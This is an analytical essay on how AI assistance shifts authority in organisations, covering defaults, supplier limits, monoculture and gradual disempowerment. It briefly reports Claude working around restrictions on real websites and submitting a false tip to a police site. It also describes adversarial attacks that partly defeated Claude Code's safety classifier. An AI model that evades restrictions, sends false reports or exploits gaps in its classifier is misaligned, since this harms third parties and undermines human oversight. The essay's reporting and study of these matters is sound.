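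Google DeepMind reported a similar pattern in October 2026. About 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. At both companies, people mostly choose the direction while AI writes the code. But "steer or contribute" is a broad category that could cover both an engineer who typed one sentence of instructions and one who worked on the change all day. The other 12% of changes needed neither kind of help, so that figure is easier to interpret.

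Company statements about the effect of this are less consistent. Google also said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Progress may have sped up in those weeks, or the company may have described the same progress differently for a different audience.

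### Anthropic withdraws internet access

Anthropic has also taken authority back from its models. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

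The suspension removed permission to act outside the company but let researchers keep testing the models in other ways. It was broader than the claims office's rule of stopping one kind of claim after one serious error. A broad suspension is sensible when nobody yet knows where else the problem might occur.

The company took much longer to notice one of these actions. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". People can intervene only in actions they know about, so a company whose agents write far more than its staff can read needs another way to find the few actions that need a person's attention.

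Once Anthropic knew, it could withdraw access without much disruption, because no customer relied on these evaluations for a service. Its tests may have become somewhat less realistic.

### What Anthropic's customers describe

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. The companies included start-ups, century-old businesses, law firms, hedge funds and trucking companies (Faisal, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, 2026). The researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the economy. Because all 58 were Anthropic's customers, the sample leaves out companies that tried Claude and gave it up. The interviews were anonymous, which may have made people more candid, but they were still talking to their employer's supplier.

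The report distinguishes top-down automation, where managers decide what to automate, from bottom-up experimentation, where employees find their own uses for AI. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026) gives examples of bottom-up experiments. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, with no programming experience, used AI to build software that monitors filtration rates. A former airport operations manager built a program to track vehicles.

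Experiments like these can give a program authority without anyone deciding to. If colleagues at the plant start adjusting equipment whenever the inspector's program indicates a change, the program in practice has authority over the process, though no manager has tested it or named anyone to maintain it. A large law firm's operations director considered building a recruitment dashboard this way, but dropped the idea after working out the costs.

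AI can also shift the work of checking onto other people. Staff at some companies spoke of "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions that a heavy user had sent to the IT team. Such a message may take seconds to write, but the recipient needs many minutes to work out what the sender wants. At another company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions. A company that measured only the sender's time would record a gain in both cases.

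Under top-down automation, some supervisors used AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to question staff about drops in productivity as they happened. Cawley (2026) likewise reports in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. One executive found that employees would not tell him how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours it saved each week walking their dogs.

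Their reluctance is understandable, since among uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while only 7% directly benefited employees. But when they hide their use of AI, managers cannot tell which decisions it already influences and may plan oversight for a division of work that no longer exists.

The most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising work around it. AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech account of the interviews, covers almost 300 uses. Tools that fitted into existing routines without changing them mostly brought very little benefit, and the people checking the output were the bottleneck. Companies may have got more from reorganised work partly because they gave it more money and attention, and a manager who has rearranged a department has a reason to report success. Still, the finding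 fits AT&T's experience that automating one task without the activities around it could raise costs.

If this is right, companies would have to undo the changes that make AI profitable before they could return the work to people. A company that keeps its old routines could return the work more easily, but it might gain too little from AI to justify buying it.

### Who will learn to make the decisions

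Only two of the 58 companies had laid off staff because of AI automation. Nine had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services, and two-thirds had reduced hiring. Reduced hiring is less visible than layoffs because nobody loses a job, but it means fewer people enter a profession and learn to make its decisions.

Anthropic's records show how this can affect beginners. The junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. The junior share changed little in non-technical departments. About a third of the company's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said that AI had led them to hire fewer people.

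These figures are shares, and Anthropic tripled in size in a year. If its technical departments also tripled, their number of junior employees doubled, and the number of senior colleagues for each junior employee rose from about four to about six. That may be good for the junior employees, who have more people to learn from, but it is less good for an industry that will need to replace those senior colleagues.

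Anthropic's hiring managers are putting more weight on judgement and autonomy and less on technical expertise. Hochstein objects that senior engineers have to start as juniors, so an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors. Any one company can recruit seniors from its competitors instead of hiring juniors, a problem that Singh and colleagues modelled. Anthropic has set up an early-warning system for jobs at risk and moves staff between departments, but 华尔街见闻 reports that Wilmers and colleagues do not think measures inside one company can solve the wider shortage of entry-level jobs.

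Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. The Decoder describes a Stanford study of millions of US salary records, which found that employment fell by 13% among young workers in occupations exposed to AI but stayed stable among their experienced colleagues. A Danish study of 25,000 workers found no measurable change in wages or hours. Microsoft researchers analysed 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant and found that knowledge workers and customer service staff were particularly exposed to AI, but they warned against equating AI's capabilities with automation.

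According to TechInformed, Anthropic's economists found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI in a March 2026 working paper, though they did find tentative signs of slower hiring of workers aged 22 to 25. In July, McCrory still saw no significant effect on the US labour market (Fortune, 2026).

These results are compatible if companies mostly keep the staff they have and hire fewer beginners. Existing workers' wages and hours would then hardly change, and total unemployment might not either, because beginners are a small part of the workforce. Higher interest rates or earlier overhiring in technology could also have reduced junior hiring, so AI may not account for all of the 13%. None of these studies measures who makes which decisions at work, and most of the recent evidence on this still comes from Anthropic.

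Beginners also need contact with experienced people. In a 2025 study of its own staff, Anthropic found that some employees who worked more with AI worked less with their colleagues. Since then, the median employee's time in meetings has risen by 20% in a year, and by 16% for technical staff who don't manage anyone. The company's growth explains part of that rise. Beginners who are invited to these meetings might learn how senior staff reach decisions.

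Some law firms among the 58 companies use a more deliberate method. AI now drafts some of the documents that junior lawyers used to write, so junior and senior lawyers review the drafts together to build the juniors' judgement. Nobody has yet shown that this works as well as drafting. Juniors hear why a senior colleague rejects a clause, but they get less practice at writing documents from scratch, and skills tend to fade without practice.

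The invented claims office could copy the idea by having a trainee join an examiner on one in five of the 2,000 unusual claims. At 36 minutes each, these 400 claims would take 240 hours of trainees' time and cost $10,000 in wages each month, or more if the discussion slowed the examiners down. The trainee should give her own decision before she hears the examiner's, because otherwise she may only learn to agree with the examiner instead of with the system.

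## How the design of assistance shapes later institutions

Organisations inherit some of their division of work from the products they buy. The simplest case is a default, the setting that applies when nobody chooses another. In a 2003 experiment by the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 42% of people said they would be organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82% when they had to opt out, though the choice was hypothetical. A default in office software can likewise determine who approves a decision before any manager has considered the question.

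### Who chose Claude Code's default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, a classifier checks Claude Code's commands instead of the user. On 22 October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans, starting the following week. Enterprise customers kept the old default at first so that their administrators could review the change. Anthropic planned to switch them too, and promised to email the administrators beforehand.

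| Choice | Who made it | Who could refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checking in new sessions | Anthropic | Users, by switching mode, and administrators, by setting another default for everybody |
| What the classifier blocks | Anthropic | Customers, in part, by adding rules or adjusting its instructions |
| Standing permission for whole classes of command | Individual users | The same users, by withdrawing it |

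An agent's actions also affect people who can't change its settings, such as a colleague who shares a file it deletes or a customer it emails.

Users had loosened the old arrangement long before Anthropic replaced it. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed almost anything. For example, a rule that lets Claude Code run any Python program lets it do whatever a Python program can do. About 62% of users had at some point turned the checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

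The new default therefore removed a human check for some users and added an automatic one for others. Auto mode ignores the broadest standing permissions, so the classifier examines commands that nobody had been checking. But Anthropic switched only users who had never chosen a default. Those who had chosen one got at most a message asking whether they wanted to switch, so the change was most likely to miss the users who needed it most, such as any who had turned all checks off.

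The classifier was probably an improvement for most people, since the testers in Anthropic's trial blocked so few dangerous commands. It also replaced many separate reviewers with one. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples meant to defeat it. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of them, down from 12%. That is a good result against deliberate attacks, but anyone who finds a gap in the classifier can use it against every customer, whereas careless reviewers miss different things at different times.

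### From a setting to a way of working

A company can change a setting in seconds, but changing the work it has arranged around that setting takes longer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that Anthropic selected as examples, so they show what can happen more than what usually does. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had begun building a check in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. He shelved it when auto mode arrived, so a product feature replaced the division of authority that Nuro had been designing for itself.

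Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, built a standard process for developing software in which agents research a task, challenge their own assumptions and write the code, stopping only when they need information they can't find. Its platform engineering manager told Vorwerck that the process was "really only possible because of auto mode". If Garner wanted people to approve each command again, it would have to redesign the process as well as change the setting.

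At the same companies, skilled users who know where to find the settings also keep some decisions for themselves. The Nuro engineer reviews any comments Claude writes on colleagues' code before they go out, and the Garner manager does not let Claude send messages for him without his approval. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, checks every step by hand when he works on live systems.

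Suppose the software supplier for the invented claims office changed a default so that the system paid ordinary and unusual claims without waiting for approval. In the first week, a manager who disliked the change could switch it back, and her 13 or so reviewers would still be at their desks. A year later, they might have left or taken other jobs. She could still switch the setting back, but she would have no one to review the 10,000 claims a month that would then need approval.

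### What a supplier's limits rule out

Customers cannot remove some of a model's limits by changing its settings. Before a supplier sells a model, it trains it towards values such as safety and honesty. Customers can write instructions and their staff can phrase questions carefully, but neither changes that training. Park calls the range of recommendations that a customer can still obtain the "behavioural feasible set".

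Suppose a system must choose between options A and B, and picks B with probability p₀ when the question is neutral. New instructions change the probability to p. Park assumes that p cannot move further from p₀ than some budget κ allows, where distance is

d(p, p₀) = p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p₀)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. To make the system favour A, the customer has to push p below one half, which is possible only if

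κ ≥ ½ ln[1/(4p₀(1 − p₀))].

The right side is 0.51 when p₀ is 90% and 1.61 when p₀ is 99%. A budget just large enough to bring the first system down to 50% would bring the second down only to about 78%. For example, an office might want to pay flood claims in the order they arrived. If its system recommends paying the poorest claimants first in 99 runs out of 100, the office's instructions might make that recommendation less frequent but still leave it the most common one.

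Nobody outside the supplier can observe κ, so Park tested how often models changed their recommendations. He wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with an option B that he expected safety training to favour. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing and monitor it (A) or stop and find the source (B). Each model answered each dilemma 50 times in neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, from shareholders, a financial crisis and competitors. Park counted a reversal when a model that favoured B in neutral wording mostly chose A under pressure.

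| Model | Dilemmas in which it favoured B | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| The same model afterwards | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

The contrast between the two Llama models is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of what Park measures as flexibility may be noise. The untrained model chose B 49% of the time overall, as a small model would if it barely understood the question. Even where it favoured B, it chose B only 58% of the time on average, so a slight push was enough to reverse its preference.

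Rigidity can also be good judgement. The threat of bankruptcy does not make contaminated food safer, so a good adviser would not change her mind on hearing about it. Park deliberately kept his prompts simple, so the experiment does not show that a company with a detailed written policy would meet the same resistance. All four models are also small and much less capable than those now on sale.

The differences between suppliers are harder to dismiss. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed its decision in response to 78% of the pressures, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in response to 11%. A company that chose between them on price would also affect how its system treats third parties.

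Park's second experiment avoids the problem of noise, because the untrained Llama had clear priorities. He asked both versions to rank five groups with competing claims in decisions such as cutting costs. Before training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of answers and customers first in 8%. Afterwards it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The weights it gave the five groups were about as far from equal as before, so training had replaced one set of priorities with another. An organisation that bought the model without running such a test would not know which priorities it had.

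### Why conflicts may go to the system

Park also argues that organisations will prefer to delegate the decisions where these limits matter most. Suppose the claims office's finance department wants more claims refused and its complaints department wants fewer. If their manager decides, one department loses to the other and may resent it. If she adopts whatever the system recommends, both can treat the result as technical. The supplier's limits make this easier, because they rule out some of the options the departments would have fought over.

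An organisation that does this repeatedly gets less practice at settling its own disagreements, so it becomes harder to stop using the system. Park proposes this but did not test it. Organisations have long hired consultants for a similar purpose, and the departments could instead argue about how to word the system's instructions or which supplier to choose. Managers would still be negotiating, but few of their colleagues would notice.

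### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Very large customers can try to renegotiate a supplier's values, though Park describes this as impossible for customers. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) had used special versions of Claude since March 2025 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that these two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

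In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk.

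Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found ample support for the department's decision to treat Claude's continued presence in its systems as a security risk.

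On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

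Neither ruling settles who should set such limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This concern has some merit, since any organisation would worry about a supplier that might object in the middle of an emergency. But as Anthropic's lawyer said at a hearing in May, a government that finds the model unsuitable can decline to buy it (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The California court likewise treated the department's freedom to choose another supplier as beyond dispute.

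That answer works only for a customer that can leave. Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from, yet the department allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. A smaller organisation with one supplier and no reserve staff might be unable either to accept a limit or to do without the product.

The dispute also shows an advantage of putting a supplier's limits in a contract. The department could read the two limits and object to them, and judges could then examine the dispute. Limits that come from training are harder to notice. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. The agency noticed because the model refused outright, but it might never have noticed if the model had answered every request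 and ranked the options by someone else's priorities. An insurer with 40 examiners would also have less influence over its supplier than a federal agency does.

### Assistance for head office or for local staff

AI can also move decisions within an organisation. Shirangi and Pittinsky expect companies to automate routine tasks first and then to centralise, because AI can combine data that used to be scattered among local staff. They cite Walmart, whose head office can predict customers' purchases more accurately than store managers can. Head office then has a reason to order the stock itself.

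After that, they see two main paths. A company may stay centralised, partly because a central system improves as it gathers more data, the kind of increasing return that Arthur modelled, and partly because managers find it easier to measure savings from automation than gains from better local decisions. Or the company may use AI to return decisions to local staff. A store manager, for example, would choose her own stock using a system that analyses local sales.

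Shirangi and Pittinsky cite a comparison of police forces in Berlin and Amsterdam, which adopted largely the same AI. In the hierarchical force, officers came under pressure to follow the recommendations, and the researchers who compared them described the system as an "algorithmic cage". They described it as an "algorithmic colleague" in the force that valued professional judgement. This is the best evidence that the technology doesn't determine the path an organisation takes, but two forces are too few to separate the effect of culture from everything else that differs between the cities.

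Whether decisions are made locally depends more on who may change the rules than on where the software runs, so one mechanism in Shirangi and Pittinsky's theoretical framework looks weak. They expect local computing to favour local decisions, because a system can process data where people collect it. But a computer in a branch office can apply head office's rule just as strictly as a computer at headquarters.

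The claims office could buy either of two equally accurate versions of the software. One gives an examiner a figure to pay and reports each departure from it to head office. The other shows her similar claims and the relevant policy clause, and lets her record warnings for colleagues in her region, such as that a local garage inflates its invoices. After three years with the first version, examiners would mostly know how to follow rules that a few people at head office knew how to write. With the second, the office could still centralise, because examiners would have recorded much of their knowledge, but two people with the same damage might receive different amounts in different regions.

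### When many organisations use one model

Centralisation can also happen across a whole industry without anybody planning it. If ten insurers use the same model, their ten decisions may contain little more information than one. Suppose each insurer estimates the cost of repairing hail damage, and the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of ρ. Averaging n such estimates is then as informative as averaging

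n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ten insurers and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 5.3 independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.8, it is about 1.2, and even a thousand insurers could not raise it above 1.25. A regulator who saw all ten agree might think the estimate well supported when they had all made the same mistake.

When insurers share a model, applicants wrongly refused by one insurer lose the most, because they need another to accept them. If ten insurers each wrongly refuse cover to 5% of applicants and their mistakes are unrelated, practically nobody is refused by all ten. If all ten run the same model on the same data, the same 5% can't get cover anywhere. Real insurers would fall somewhere between, since they differ in their instructions, records and willingness to take on risk.

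The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that the harm from firms sharing an algorithm can outweigh the benefit of its better accuracy. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates, and each does better by using a shared algorithm than by relying on its own less accurate judgement. Yet the firms may together end up with worse employees than if neither had used the algorithm, and neither firm has a reason to be the only one to stop.

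Direct evidence is limited to test scenarios. In Park's experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same option in all 2,000 answers to neutrally worded questions, so buying from a rival supplier may not restore an independent opinion. But Park wrote the dilemmas so that one option would appeal to safety-trained models, and the models' answers might differ more on ordinary claims. Adding human reviewers may not restore variety either, because participants in Anthropic's trial followed their agent 86% of the time.

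Human experts share errors too, because they attend the same courses and read the same manuals. One clear benefit of a shared model is that when somebody discovers it undervalues hail damage, the supplier can correct it for every insurer at once. Whether an industry gains or loses from sharing a model depends on how often people who don't rely on it can discover such errors.

### Gradual disempowerment

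*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the concern about dependence on AI from single organisations to whole societies. It argues that people could lose control of their institutions without anyone intending it or any AI seizing power.

One argument starts from the reasons institutions serve people. People control institutions deliberately, through means such as voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people, since companies need workers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who ignores voters still has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI takes over this work, institutions can neglect people with fewer consequences for themselves. Competition pushes them towards replacing people anyway, because an organisation that keeps them may lose to one that does not.

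As an example with invented figures, suppose the claims office's directors order staff to refuse valid claims under $500, hoping that few claimants will appeal. If 40 examiners each have an independent 5% chance of reporting this to the regulator, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. If the system decides every claim and only two people see the instruction, the chance falls to about 10%. Examiners are less independent than this assumes. Many officials applied the rules in the Robodebt and Dutch benefits scandals, so dependence on human staff is an imperfect protection.

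Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. Companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and governments that tax AI companies instead of wages might listen more to those companies. AI-made news and entertainment could change what people want from companies and governments. The next table separates the steps that researchers have measured from those supported only by argument.

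| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| AI can do much of the work that institutions need | Measured for many tasks; a forecast for most whole occupations |
| Competition makes organisations replace people even when people collectively lose by it | Argued |
| Institutions serve people less when they need them less | Measured indirectly, with disputed results |
| Votes, property and courts will not make up the difference | Argued |
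| Losses in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another | Argued |
| The result becomes practically irreversible | Argued; the evidence on lock-in concerns single technologies and organisations |

States with large oil revenues offer indirect evidence, because they depend less on their citizens' taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and reported in 2011 that reliance on oil and minerals had not generally promoted dictatorship. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions built before the oil wealth can survive it. But Norway still needed Norwegians to run its schools, police and army, so the comparison cannot show what would happen to a state that needed almost nobody.

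One reply is that rights do not depend on work. Pensioners produce little that employers need, yet politicians court them because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners, and nobody knows how much of their influence they would keep if few people worked. Another reply is that people could own the AI systems, or shares in the companies that do, and live on the returns. This would protect people with substantial property, but it would protect others only if governments redistributed some of that property.

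Others agree that the danger is real but expect AI to help people avoid it. If everyone had a reliable AI adviser, people could see the trend early and agree to stop it. Awareness alone would not be enough, because an organisation that kept its staff while its rivals cut theirs would still lose business. But governments have solved this kind of problem before, with limits on pollution and working hours that bind every company at once. The remaining disagreement is over whether voters would demand such limits while governments still depended on the public.

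Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that widespread automation removes a protection people rarely think about. They do not show that the remaining protections would fail, and because the loss would be slow, people would have many chances to respond. Responding would be harder, though, if each organisation had already dismissed the staff and scrapped the procedures it would need to work differently.

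### Designs that leave more arrangements open

An organisation can't do much about the future of the state, but it can buy and configure its own systems in ways that leave it more choices later. The costs below are based on the invented wages for the claims office and assume that a second software licence costs $60,000 a year.

| Design choice | What stays possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New defaults wait for an administrator's consent | The office decides who approves claims | Delay in adopting defaults that may be safer |
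| The office tests the supplier's limits before buying and after each update | Choosing a supplier whose recommendations fit the office's policies | About $1,700 in staff time to write 20 test cases, plus computing |
| A second supplier's model separately decides 10% of ordinary claims | A second opinion and a partly tested replacement | About $69,000 a year |
| Examiners in ten regions write some of their own rules | Local knowledge, and staff who can write rules | About $27,000 for each round of seeded tests, instead of $2,700 |
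| Two people outside the claims department approve any rule that increases refusals | An objection before the rule takes effect | A few hours per rule, and slower responses to fraud |

Waiting for consent can delay a safer check. If an administrator had taken three months to consider Claude Code's new default, her colleagues would have spent that time relying on manual review, the weaker check in Anthropic's trial. A supplier could reduce this conflict between consent and safety by switching on the automatic check at once while still sending a few kinds of action to a person, as Nuro's engineer had planned. Customers would still be interrupted for those actions, but could choose which ones justified an interruption.

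The second model's value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Both systems would decide the same 800 ordinary claims a month, and each would get about 16 wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 31 claims, and settling those would cost about $780 a month. If they shared half their mistakes, they would disagree on only 16 claims, and eight of the first system's errors would go unnoticed. The office should therefore test both on closed files before paying for the second licence. If they share most of their mistakes, an examiner who decides a sample of claims unaided is a better source of independent opinion.

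Regional rules and outside approval cost little compared with the $2.4 million a year that the office saves on examiners, but they need people who understand claims well enough to write a rule or object to one. The supplier has to agree to seek consent for new defaults, and it has less reason to agree once the office can't easily leave. The office should ask for this in the first contract, while other suppliers are still bidding.
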